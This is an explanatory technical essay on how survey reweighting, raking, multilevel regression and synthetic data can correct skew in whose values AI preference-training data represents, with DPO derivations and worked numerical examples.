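# Reweighting and synthetic data as ways to correct whose values AI training data represents

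## Whose values alignment data carries, and the two ways it can be wrong

Alignment data consists of the example answers and human judgments that developers use to make a language model behave as people want. Training on this data changes which replies the model is likely to produce. The judgments come from raters, who compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A few thousand raters, or sometimes a few dozen, stand in for everyone who will later use the model.

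Raters seldom represent the wider population well. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, note that rater pools are typically convenience samples, made up of people who were easy to recruit, and that few public datasets record enough about their raters for anyone to measure the skew. One way to correct this is reweighting, which counts the answers of under-represented people more heavily, as a pollster does with a sample that has too few young men. Another is synthetic data, in which a second language model, the generator, writes the answers that the missing people might have given. Which method helps depends on whether the data has the wrong mix of people or records answers that differ from the ones those people would really give.

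### How values enter a model

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage involves different people. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after pretraining. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. The model has learned facts from its training text, but it has also learned the outlooks of the people who wrote that text, which nobody selected.

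The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Human writers used to supply most of these examples, but stronger language models now do. Preference fine-tuning then trains the model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred. Many developers also add reinforcement learning afterward on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where a rater's taste hardly matters.

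*Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances on value-laden questions through the later stages of training and found that the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning had the most influence. Fine-tuning pulled the models toward the values in those answers, and the effect persisted. Preference training on widely used datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets express nearly the same values. When the researchers built synthetic pairs with a deliberately wide gap in values, preference training did override what the models had learned before. Preference training can therefore change a model's values, but only if the paired responses differ in the values they express. A developer who corrects the mix of raters on a dataset without such differences should expect little change.

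Pretraining also affects a model's values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines reward models, which developers train on preference pairs to score responses. The researchers scored every token in the vocabulary as a response, to see which ones each reward model ranked highest and lowest, and classified the results with tools from psycholinguistics. Reward models built on Llama differed in their values from those built on Google's Gemma, and the researchers traced the differences to the probabilities that the pretrained models assign. The differences remained when they trained their own reward models on different bases with the same source and quantity of preference data, so preferences from the same raters can produce models with different values.

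### From one rater's choice to a changed model

The most widely used way to train on pairs without a separate reward model is direct preference optimization, or DPO. Consider a prompt that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, use as an illustration: a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." One reply offers the comfort of faith, and the other says that healing takes time. A rater picks the faith reply. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one. The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is then

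$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_c - \Delta_r)\big), \qquad \text{where } \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy made before this stage began. $\Delta_c$ is how much training has shifted the log-probability of the chosen reply, and $\Delta_r$ is the same for the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger constant $\beta$ holds the model closer to its starting point. At the first step the two copies are identical, so both shifts are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the faith reply and lowers that of the secular reply. The updates are strong while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and fade once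 it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

The loss depends only on the gap between the changes in the two replies' log-probabilities. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss drops to 0.47 if the log-probability of the faith reply rises by 2 and that of the secular reply falls by 3. It drops to the same figure if the log-probability of the faith reply *falls* by 1 and that of the secular reply falls by 6. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to replies outside the training data. A vote for the faith reply therefore guarantees only that it becomes more likely relative to the secular reply.

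DPO's formula has no term for the rater. Every pair counts the same, so someone who labels sixty pairs has three times the influence of someone who labels twenty. DPO also relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which gives each reply a single hidden score and treats preferences as noisy readings of it. It therefore handles principled disagreement between raters as if one person were answering inconsistently.

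What happens to a disagreement follows from the loss. Suppose a share $s$ of raters prefers the faith reply and the rest prefer the secular one. The average loss is smallest when $\sigma$ of the margin equals $s$, which means that training multiplies the odds of the faith reply over the secular one by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta$ at 0.1 and raters evenly split, the factor is 1 and the model doesn't change. With 70% in favour, the factor is about 4,800. Real training stops well short of this exact minimum, and most preference datasets have only one rater per prompt, so the averaging happens only approximately, across similar prompts. The mix of raters still determines which way the model moves, and a modest majority can move it a long way.

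DPO adjusts the distribution that the earlier training stages produced, so unfairness in that distribution can remain even when the panel is fair. If pretraining and the example answers made the secular reply a thousand times likelier than the faith reply, a perfectly representative and evenly divided panel would leave that ratio unchanged.

### Who the raters are

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) has the best-documented pool of participants. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research tasks, conversed with 21 language models and scored the replies. Of these, 969, or 64.6%, described themselves as white. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives this figure as over 65%, which is slightly too high. While 22.5% of participants were born in the United States and 19.5% in the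 United Kingdom, 49% lived in one of the two countries. Nearly 59% held a university degree, half had no religion, and 2.1% were Muslim. Sixty participants came from Asia outside the Middle East, where more than half of humanity lives.

Part of this was deliberate. Kirk and colleagues wanted samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and Prolific offered those only for the US and the UK, with a minimum of 300 people each. Elsewhere they ran 33 country studies with quotas to balance the regions, but the platform's remaining workers cluster in Europe and North America, and everyone had to speak English. Whether PRISM is skewed depends on the target population, the people whose values the data ought to represent. PRISM is badly skewed relative to the world's population, but its US sample is fairly close to American adults, although Kirk and colleagues found some departure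 from recent census figures.

Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues released, is larger and less English. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters, and two thirds of the comparisons are in other languages. The raters come from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and a subset of 2,215 is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. The dataset adds depth, but it has no raters from Africa, East Asia or the Middle East, and reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

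For the commercial pools behind well-known models the record is thin and mostly old. Kirk and colleagues gathered what the laboratories had published in their early papers:

| Early pool | People with recorded demographics | Residence | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless assistant | 28 | all US | 67.9% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT | 19 of 40 | 22% Philippines, 22% Bangladesh, 17% US | 31.6% |
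| DeepMind, Sparrow | 533 | all UK | 81.0% |

The 28 people in the Anthropic row contributed more than 80% of the feedback in that project. More than half of the people who answered OpenAI's survey were Asian, which complicates the common claim that alignment data is simply Western. Nearly nine in ten had a degree. The pools were skewed in different ways, so a correction that suited one would have harmed another.

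Nothing comparable is public for current models. Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of the process. Professional workers do the labelling, usually through specialist firms, and laboratories treat the results as a competitive advantage. The workers have detailed instructions, but Lambert leaves open whether they follow those or their own values. In most of the popular open datasets, a strong language model now picks the winner of each pair. A model has no demographics, so its own leanings take the place of the raters' demographics.

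Scraped pages seldom state their writers' age, country or religion, so nobody can compile for pretraining text the demographic breakdown that PRISM reports for its participants. Kirk and colleagues point out that these writers take part involuntarily, and that unequal representation among them risks homogenizing cultures and stereotyping minorities. A developer can give raters a questionnaire but can't reach whoever wrote a forum post in 2011, so any weighting of pretraining text has to rely on rough proxies such as language.

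PRISM tested whether the mix of raters affects how well a model suits the people who use it. The researchers drew groups of participants from the US sample, let each group choose its favourite of the 21 models by average rating, and measured how well that model suited the whole sample. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white participants appeared to choose slightly better than mixed groups by the whole sample's average, but that average concealed that their choices left non-white participants worse off. No model could please everyone, since the most popular one was the top choice only 45% of the time. The groups chose among finished models and did not train any, so the test shows that it matters who does the rating, but not how much it matters in training.

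### Demographics and views

All of these figures measure demographic skew, meaning the wrong mix of ages, countries, and ethnicities. But the data should carry the target population's views, and a pool can have the right demographics and still have the wrong mix of views.

Demographics carry information about values. Agarwal and colleagues took 500 people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, a large international survey, and trained a simple classifier to guess which of five countries each person was from. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked at differences within countries. They had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses from a common set, so that differences in topic could not explain differences in rating. Men rated the responses 18%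 less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. They then trained separate models on the ratings of opposed groups and found that the models' behaviour differed by 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points when scored by another language model.

The same experiment found that people within a demographic or political group often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For toxicity ratings, it was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among white raters and 0.44 among Black raters. Carelessness and noise explain some of that disagreement, but hardly all of it. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from five countries and placed each person on two axes, from traditional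 to secular values and from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression. In every country most people were near the middle and a substantial share fell in each of the four corners, so a sample of fifty Brazilians can match the census and still come entirely from one corner.

Raters can differ from other people their age because they choose to become raters, and that choice is related to what they think. Suppose half the population is over 50, and that 70% of the over-50s and 30% of younger people prefer the faith reply. The true figure is then 50%. Now suppose that 80% of a platform's workers are from the younger group, and that the older people who sign up are more secular than their peers, so only half of them prefer the faith reply. The raw pool gives 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50, or 34%. Reweighting by age raises this to 40%, which is still ten points too low, because it can't recover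 the views of the more religious older people who never signed up.

Balancing on more attributes helps only with the attributes included. The balanced part of Community Alignment uses three. Sana and colleagues use seven, including religion and marital status, to weight PRISM's raters through a simulated lottery for citizens' panels. Neither list includes political views. Developers balance on attributes the census records, which don't include opinions about abortion or grief.

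### Composition error and response error

A short piece of algebra separates the two faults. Hou and Wang (2026), in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, set it out for surveys that language models answer in place of people, though it holds for any dataset in which groups give answers. Let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ in the target population and $q_g$ its share in the data. Let $\mu_g$ be the proportion of the group that would really give a certain answer, and $\nu_g$ the proportion that gives it in the data. The error in the overall average is

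$$\sum_g q_g \nu_g - \sum_g p_g \mu_g = \underbrace{\sum_g (q_g - p_g)\,\nu_g}_{\text{composition error}} + \underbrace{\sum_g p_g\,(\nu_g - \mu_g)}_{\text{response error}}$$

Composition error arises because groups appear in the wrong proportions. Response error arises because the answers on record for a group differ from those the group would give. Hou and Wang work through a case with two groups, and to keep the running example, let the answer be a preference for the faith reply:

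| | Group A | Group B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of target population | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| True preference for faith reply | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Share of generated data | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Preference in generated data | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The data overrepresents group A, which likes the faith reply less, and this lowers the average by 0.08 (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.20 × 0.80 = −0.08). The generator also overstates the preference in both groups, which raises the average by 0.10. The two errors nearly cancel, leaving a total error of 0.02, so an auditor who compared only the averages would pass this dataset.

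Suppose a developer then corrects the shares to half and half. The average becomes 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.60, and the error grows from 0.02 to 0.10. The shares are now right, but the error in them had been offsetting most of the other error. DPO magnifies the difference. With $\beta$ again at 0.1, the formula for divided raters shows that the true even split leaves the odds of the faith reply unchanged, the uncorrected data roughly doubles them, and the corrected data multiplies them by 58.

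Response errors can also cancel each other out. In another of Hou and Wang's examples, the two groups are equal in size and their true figures are 0.30 and 0.70, but the generated data puts both at 0.50. The overall average is still correct, but the difference between the groups is lost. This makes the data very poor for training a model meant to serve both groups, and checking the average would not reveal the problem.

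Hou and Wang note that the sizes of composition error and response error depend on which distribution serves as the reference, though in the worked case either choice gives the same answer because the generator is off by the same amount in both groups. The choice of groups matters more. On the platform with the secular pensioners, if age is the only attribute on file, the ten points that remain after weighting are response error, because the answers on record for the over-50s are not those the over-50s would give. If the developer also knows who is religious, and the pool contains some religious older people, part of those ten points becomes composition error, which weighting can correct. Viewpoint skew that remains after a demographic correction is response error relative to the demographic groups, and it occurs in human data as well as synthetic data.

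Weighting corrects only composition error. It changes how much each person's answer counts but not the answers themselves, so errors in the answers remain within any group that the weights treat as a unit. It also cannot add the views of people missing from the data, and Community Alignment has no Kenyan participants. A generator can write pairs for people who never took part, and enough of them to give each group its intended share, so composition error on the chosen attributes can fall to zero by construction. But this introduces a new response error, the difference between what the generator writes for Kenyans and what Kenyans would say. Writing more pairs does not reduce this error, and it cannot be measured from demographic records. As Hou and Wang point out, two populations could share the same demographic profile but hold different views, and a generator working from the profile alone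 would write the same data for both. Distinguishing them requires answers from the people themselves, or an assumption about what those answers would be.

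## How survey weights are computed and what they cost

Weighting is easiest to follow in a survey that picks people by chance, because the organizers know how likely each person was to be included. Suppose a survey invites one in 100 city residents and one in 1,000 rural residents. Each city respondent then stands for 100 people and each rural respondent for 1,000, so a rural answer should count ten times as much. In general, a person $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ of selection gets the weight $w_i$, and the weighted average of the answers $y_i$ estimates the population average:

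$$w_i = \frac{1}{\pi_i}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For example, $y_i$ might be 1 if person $i$ prefers the faith reply and 0 if they prefer the secular one. If the probabilities are right, these inverse-probability weights remove composition error on average over many repetitions of the survey.

Raters sign themselves up, and nobody knows how likely any given person was to do so. Any weights for such a convenience sample therefore depend on an estimate of that likelihood.

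### Weighting a pool of volunteers

The simplest estimate comes from comparing group sizes. In cell poststratification, the researcher divides the population into cells, such as women over 50 without a degree, and gives everyone in cell $g$ the weight

$$w_g = \frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where $p_g$ is the cell's share of the target population and $q_g$ its share of the sample. A cell whose members signed up at half the average rate gets a weight of 2. This is still inverse-probability weighting, with one estimated probability for each cell.

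Take a pool of 1,000 raters in which 50 belong to a group that makes up 30% of the target population:

| | Raters | Share of pool | Share of population | Weight per rater | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-represented group | 50 | 5% | 30% | 6 | 300 |
| Everyone else | 950 | 95% | 70% | 0.74 | 700 |

If 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else prefer the faith reply, support is 42% in the raw pool and 52% after weighting (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 40).

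When weights must account for many attributes, a model can estimate each person's chance of taking part. In *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, a Pew Research Center study, Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018) describe combining the volunteers with a dataset that mirrors the population, then training a classifier to tell which of the two each record came from. A volunteer's weight is the estimated probability of coming from the population dataset divided by the estimated probability of coming from the volunteers. Someone with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a weight of 4.

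Small probabilities make such weights unstable. If the estimated chance of taking part falls from 2% to 1%, the weight doubles, and a few people can dominate the result. Many pollsters therefore cap large weights, which leaves some of the composition error uncorrected. The Korean election-poll standards described in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) allow weighting ratios for sex, age and region only between 0.7 and 1.5, far below the weight of 6 that a group might need.

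### The price in precision

Unequal weights make an estimate noisier, because more of the result depends on fewer people. Kish's formula for the effective sample size measures the loss:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the pool of 1,000, the weights sum to 1,000. Their squares sum to 50 × 36 for the small group plus 950 × 0.543 for everyone else, or about 2,316. Dividing the square of the weights' sum, 1,000,000, by 2,316 gives an effective sample size of about 432. The weighted pool is as precise as 432 equally weighted raters, so the margin of error for a proportion near one half widens from 3.1 to 4.7 percentage points. The ratio of the real size to the effective size, here 2.3, is the design effect.

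Nearly all of that loss comes from having only 50 raters in the small group. If individual answers vary equally in both groups, those 50 people produce 78% of the variance in the weighted average. Recruiting another 950 people from the majority would raise the effective sample size only to 486, while recruiting another 50 from the small group would raise it to 706. Weighting also doesn't make estimates for the small group itself more precise. Its members all carry the same weight, so a figure for the group alone still rests on 50 people and has a margin of error of about 14 points.

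Capping the weight at 3 would raise the effective sample size to 748, but the group would then count for 17.6% of the total instead of 30%. This would be an improvement by Kish's formula, which measures only the precision lost to unequal weights, not bias.

### Raking when only the totals are known

Cell weights require the population share of every combination of attributes. Often a researcher knows only the separate totals, or margins. For example, they might know how many people are over 50 and how many have a degree, but not how many people over 50 have a degree. Raking, which needs only the margins, adjusts the weights to match one margin, then the next, and repeats until they match all of them.

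Suppose 100 raters are mostly young graduates, and the target population is half older people and 40% graduates. Each row below shows the weighted number of raters in each cell after one step.

| | Younger, degree | Younger, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree | Total younger | Total with degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters recruited | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Fit age | 35.7 | 14.3 | 33.3 | 16.7 | 50 | 69.0 |
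| Fit education | 20.7 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 48.4 | 40 |
| Fit age again | 21.4 | 28.6 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50 | 40.1 |
| Fit education again | 21.3 | 28.7 | 18.7 | 31.3 | 50.0 | 40 |
| Weight per rater | 0.43 | 1.43 | 0.93 | 3.13 | | |
| Actual population | 28 | 22 | 12 | 38 | 50 | 40 |

The first step multiplies both younger cells by 50/70 and both older cells by 50/30. This corrects the age split but leaves 69% with degrees, so the second step multiplies the graduates by 40/69.0 and the rest by 60/31.0. That moves the age split slightly off target, and one more round brings both margins within a hundredth of a percentage point of their targets. After weighting, the 100 raters have an effective sample size of about 60.

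In the last row, the age and education margins both match the population, but the combinations of age and education do not. Older graduates make up 18.7% of the raked data but 12% of the population, and there are too few older people without degrees. Raking multiplies each row or column of the age-by-education table by a single number, so it cannot change how strongly age and education are associated in the sample. Before raking and after every step, the odds of having a degree are 1.25 times as high for younger raters as for older ones, compared with about 4 times in the population.

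If age and education each shift preferences by a fixed amount, the errors in the four cells cancel and the raked average is correct. But if 80% of older people without degrees prefer the faith reply and 30% of everyone else do, the raked data gives 45.7%, while the true figure is 49%. Hou and Wang note more generally that raking can align the margins while leaving errors in the interactions.

A carefully built dataset can differ little from the population it represents. Song and Hong compared a million simulated Korean profiles, published by the chipmaker Nvidia, with official counts by sex, age and province. The share of any subgroup defined by those attributes was off by at most 1.81 percentage points before raking and 0.73 afterwards. Cell weighting eliminated the error because all 204 cells contained profiles.

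### Thin and empty cells

Cell weighting fails when a cell that exists in the population has nobody in the sample, because the formula would divide by zero. Empty cells appear quickly as the number of attributes grows. Seven attributes with three categories each make 2,187 cells, more than the 1,500 participants in PRISM.

A researcher can merge the empty cell with a neighbouring one. If no Muslim women over 50 took part, other women over 50 can represent them, on the assumption that the two groups would answer alike. Raking doesn't require participants in every combination, but it makes a similar substitution less visibly by giving the Muslims who did take part more weight until they account for all Muslims. Raking may also find no solution in very small samples. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, found that it sometimes could not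 meet its targets at the smallest sample sizes tested, which started at 50 people.

Multilevel regression with poststratification, usually shortened to MRP, handles thin cells by modelling the answers. *A Unified Bayesian Model for Voter Turnout Estimation* (2026) divides it into three parts: a regression that predicts each answer from demographics, a rule that pools information across sparse categories, and a final average that uses census counts. For cell $c$ the predicted share preferring the faith reply might be

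$$\hat\theta_c = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{age}[c]} + \beta_{\text{religion}[c]} + \dots\big), \qquad \beta_{\text{age}[j]} \sim \text{Normal}(0, \tau_{\text{age}}^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in DPO and each $\beta$ is the effect of belonging to a category. The Normal distribution pulls each effect toward zero, and the data determine $\tau$, which sets how strong the pull is. The population estimate is then the average of the cell predictions, weighted by the number of people $N_c$ in each cell:

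$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_c N_c \hat\theta_c}{\sum_c N_c}$$

Pooling pulls a group's estimate toward the overall average, more strongly when the group has few raters. Suppose half of all raters prefer the faith reply, groups typically differ from that average by 10 points, and 80% of the raters in one group prefer it. With 5 raters from that group, the pooled estimate is about 55%, because five answers could easily be a fluke. With 50 raters it is 70%, and with 500 it is 79%. If a group has no raters, its estimate is based on the attributes it shares with other groups. *PoSSUM* (2025), a protocol for polling social-media users with language models, fills its empty quotas this way.

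Pooling can greatly reduce noise. Kim drew small random samples from a Korean survey of 8,675 people and used them to estimate how many men and women in each of seven age bands used services such as YouTube. A pooled model with 100 respondents was as accurate as separate estimates for each group with roughly 400. However, its uncertainty intervals were too narrow and became less reliable as the samples grew. Because the samples were random, the test measured how well pooling works with small samples but not with self-selected ones.

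Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) applied the method to judgments of chatbots in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, in which 23,404 people in the US and UK compared 28 models in conversation. The researchers estimated an overall score for each model, added pooled adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, and weighted the results to the census. Age divided people most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political ones. One Mistral model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over.

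MRP can make small groups look much like everybody else. A group of five whose members actually favour the faith reply by 80% ends up with an estimate of 55%. The estimate also depends on the model of the answers being right. Some survey estimators are doubly robust, which means they stay accurate if either the model of who takes part or the model of the answers is correct, but according to *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), nobody has shown this for MRP. Mercer and colleagues note that MRP also needs a separate model for each question, while one set of survey weights serves a whole survey. This makes MRP harder to use with preference data, which covers thousands of prompts. Survey weights are easier to apply because each rater's term in a training loss can simply be multiplied by that rater's weight.

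### When volunteers think differently from everyone else

All of these methods require that the researcher know the make-up of the target population and that the sampled members of each cell resemble the unsampled ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), which uses poststratification to estimate how much of the web AI has written, states both requirements for web pages. In a survey of people, the second requirement means that those who take part must think like those in the same cell who do not. Prosser and Mellon, quoted in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), call this the assumption that "respondents mirror non-respondents within weighting categories."

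A simple relation shows what happens when they don't. If people who prefer the faith reply sign up at rate $r_1$ and others in the same cell at rate $r_0$, then

$$\text{odds in the sample} = \text{odds in the cell} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

On the platform with the secular pensioners, the gap between 70% and 50% means that religious pensioners joined at 43% of the rate of secular ones. Weighting by age doesn't change that ratio.

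Much smaller differences can do serious damage in a large population. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the error of an unweighted sample average is exactly

$$\rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \text{SD}(y)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part and the answer, $f$ is the share of the population in the sample, and $\text{SD}(y)$ is the standard deviation of the answers. Meng's example pools all the polls from the last weeks of the 2016 US presidential race, which by a rough guess reached 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. Data from a large academic election survey put $\rho$ for Trump support at about −0.005. In an even race, this means that 0.95% of Trump's supporters respond and 1.05% of everyone else, so the sample shows Trump at 47.5%. A simple random sample of about 400 people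 would do as well. The usual formula would give the 2.3 million answers a margin of error below a tenth of a point. Meng's 400 is the size of a random sample with the same total error, including bias, so it measures something different from Kish's 432.

Weights may shrink the correlation in this identity, but they also increase the middle term to $\sqrt{(1-f+\text{CV}^2)/f}$, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For the 1,000 raters, $\text{CV}^2$ is 1.32 and the middle term grows by about half, so the weights bring the estimate closer to the truth only if they cut the correlation by more than a third. Meng concludes that weighting often helps but cannot realistically reduce the correlation to the level that random sampling guarantees.

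Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to the same survey series and found a similar result for the 2024 election. The survey still under-represented Trump voters, even though it picks respondents from an online panel to match the demographics of American adults. State samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas. By Meng's measure, they were only as accurate as simple random samples of 12 to 22 people, with Vermont's equivalent to 12 and Texas's to 19.

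Mercer and colleagues checked over 30,000 interviews, conducted in 2016 with three online panels, against 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys, such as voting, volunteering and owning a tablet. Unweighted, the panels were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Raking on age, sex, race, education and region reduced this to 7.7, and adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity reduced it to 6.3. No method got below 6, and the most elaborate ones beat raking by at most 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the bias after raking stayed at 6.3.

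The political variables helped most on closely related questions. For voting and contacting officials, the average error was 22.3 points before weighting. Demographic weights reduced it by 2.9 points, and the fuller set reduced it by 11.7. Estimated support for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, fell from 51% to 46% once the weights included politics. On personal finances, the extra variables made the estimates slightly worse. The study may understate how well weighting works. The panels had already filled demographic quotas, which left demographic weights less to correct, and some of the remaining error may come from inaccurate answers, which *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) describes as a significant problem in opt-in surveys. Even so, a developer who weights raters by age, sex and ethnicity should expect modest gains,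 and should ask raters about religion and politics if the prompts touch on either. The population figures for party and ideology have to come from outside the census, and Mercer and colleagues combined several surveys to get theirs.

In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) tested MRP, which the Pew study did not. They estimated the 2020 and 2024 presidential vote in 436 congressional districts, using age, gender, race, education and the results of the previous election. On average, the estimates were 16 to 18 points too low for the Republicans. Pooling also made the districts look too similar, so the errors were larger in strongly Republican districts. The errors arose mainly because Republicans responded less often than Democrats with the same demographics, which violated the second requirement.

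Metrick and Wang then measured the error against the 2020 results and applied the same correction to 2024. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true result in 98.2% of districts. This kind of correction requires a record of the whole population's answers. Developers have no comparable record of which chatbot replies people prefer, so they can't measure this way how raters differ from other people of the same age and education.

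### Which population to weight to

Every formula so far takes the population shares $p_g$ as given, but these shares depend on the target population. A developer might want a model to reflect all adults in a country or only the model's users, and the weights for the two can differ widely.

Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants, recruited through Prolific. To find the make-up of the target population, Zou multiplied the number of adults in each age and education group by the share of that group who use AI. Weighting to those figures barely disturbed the sample, while weighting to all adults disturbed it a great deal:

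| Weighted to | Design effect | Effective sample size | Mainly use ChatGPT | Mainly use Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 1.13 | about 1,800 | 58% | 25% |
| All adults | 3.20 | about 620 | 52% | 31% |

Only 72 of the respondents were 65 or older, so matching all adults puts a heavy load on a few older people.

The same choice would change the 1,000-rater example. Suppose members of the under-represented group use AI half as often as other people. They are 30% of adults but 17.6% of users, so their weight falls from 6 to about 3.5 and the effective sample size rises from 432 to 748. Capping the weight at 3 produced the same relative weights, so that cap gives the group exactly its share of users, although it leaves the group short of its share of adults.

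Even official counts of all adults vary with their date and with whether they include foreign residents. A larger problem is that a sample of users contains no non-users. Zou rejects the all-adult target for this reason, which is sound for a study of market shares. A developer could still want a model to reflect all adults, because people who never use a chatbot are still affected by what it tells others. But giving more weight to older AI users would not supply the views of older people who avoid AI, whose reasons for doing so may well be related to what they would want it to say.

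## Weighting raters during preference training

DPO computes a loss for each preference pair and averages the results. To make some raters count for more, a developer can replace the plain average with a weighted one. If rater $i$ has survey weight $w_i$ and supplied $N_i$ pairs, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the DPO loss on the $j$-th of them, the weighted loss is

$$L_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i \left(\frac{1}{N_i}\sum_j \ell_{ij}\right)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

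The inner average gives each rater a single loss, however many pairs they supplied, and the outer average weights the raters.

### What a weight changes

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derived the push that each pair gives the model's parameters. With weights, and leaving out the constant $\sum_i w_i$, it becomes

$$\frac{w_i}{N_i}\;\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_r - \Delta_c)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big]$$

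The weight changes the size of the update but not its direction. The $\sigma$ term shrinks the update to almost zero on pairs that the model already ranks correctly, so even a sixfold weight has little effect there. Where all raters agree, weights therefore mostly affect how fast the model learns.

Rater weights affect what the model learns where raters disagree. In the pool of 1,000 raters, weighting raised support for the faith reply from 42% to 52%. With $\beta$ at 0.1, exactly minimizing the unweighted loss would cut the odds of the faith reply to about a twenty-fifth of their starting value, while exactly minimizing the weighted loss would roughly double them.

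Dividing by $N_i$ keeps prolific raters from drowning out the weights. Take a rater from the majority with a weight of 0.74 and 60 pairs, and one from the small group with a weight of 6 and 20 pairs:

| | Majority rater's share of the loss | Small-group rater's share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 75% | 25% |
| Survey weights only | 27% | 73% |
| Survey weights divided by number of pairs | 11% | 89% |

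Only the last row matches the ratio of 0.74 to 6 set by the survey weights. The problem occurs in PRISM, where participants scored several replies at each turn of a conversation. Sana and colleagues paired any two replies with different scores, however small the gap, so four replies with four different scores yield six pairs. The average rater had 41 pairs.

### Weighting the loss or resampling the data

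A developer could instead keep the loss as it is and change how often each rater's pairs are sampled. Each draw would pick a rater with probability proportional to $w_i$ and then one of that rater's pairs at random. On average, this updates the model in the same direction as weighting the loss.

Models train on small random batches, though, and individual batches behave differently under the two methods. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, worked out the difference for two groups. If $G_g$ is the push from a typical pair in group $g$, the average squared size of a single push is

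$$\text{resampling: } \sum_g p_g \lVert G_g \rVert^2 \qquad\qquad \text{weighting: } \sum_g \frac{p_g^2}{q_g} \lVert G_g \rVert^2$$

For the group with 5% of the raters and 30% of the population, and with pushes of equal size, the second sum is 0.09/0.05 + 0.49/0.95, or 2.3 times the first. This ratio is also the pool's design effect. In weighted training, pairs from the small group come up rarely but cause large updates when they do. In a toy problem with a 40/60 population and a 90/10 sample, An and colleagues found that the weighted version jumped from the best solution to a worse one, while the resampled version stayed at the best one.

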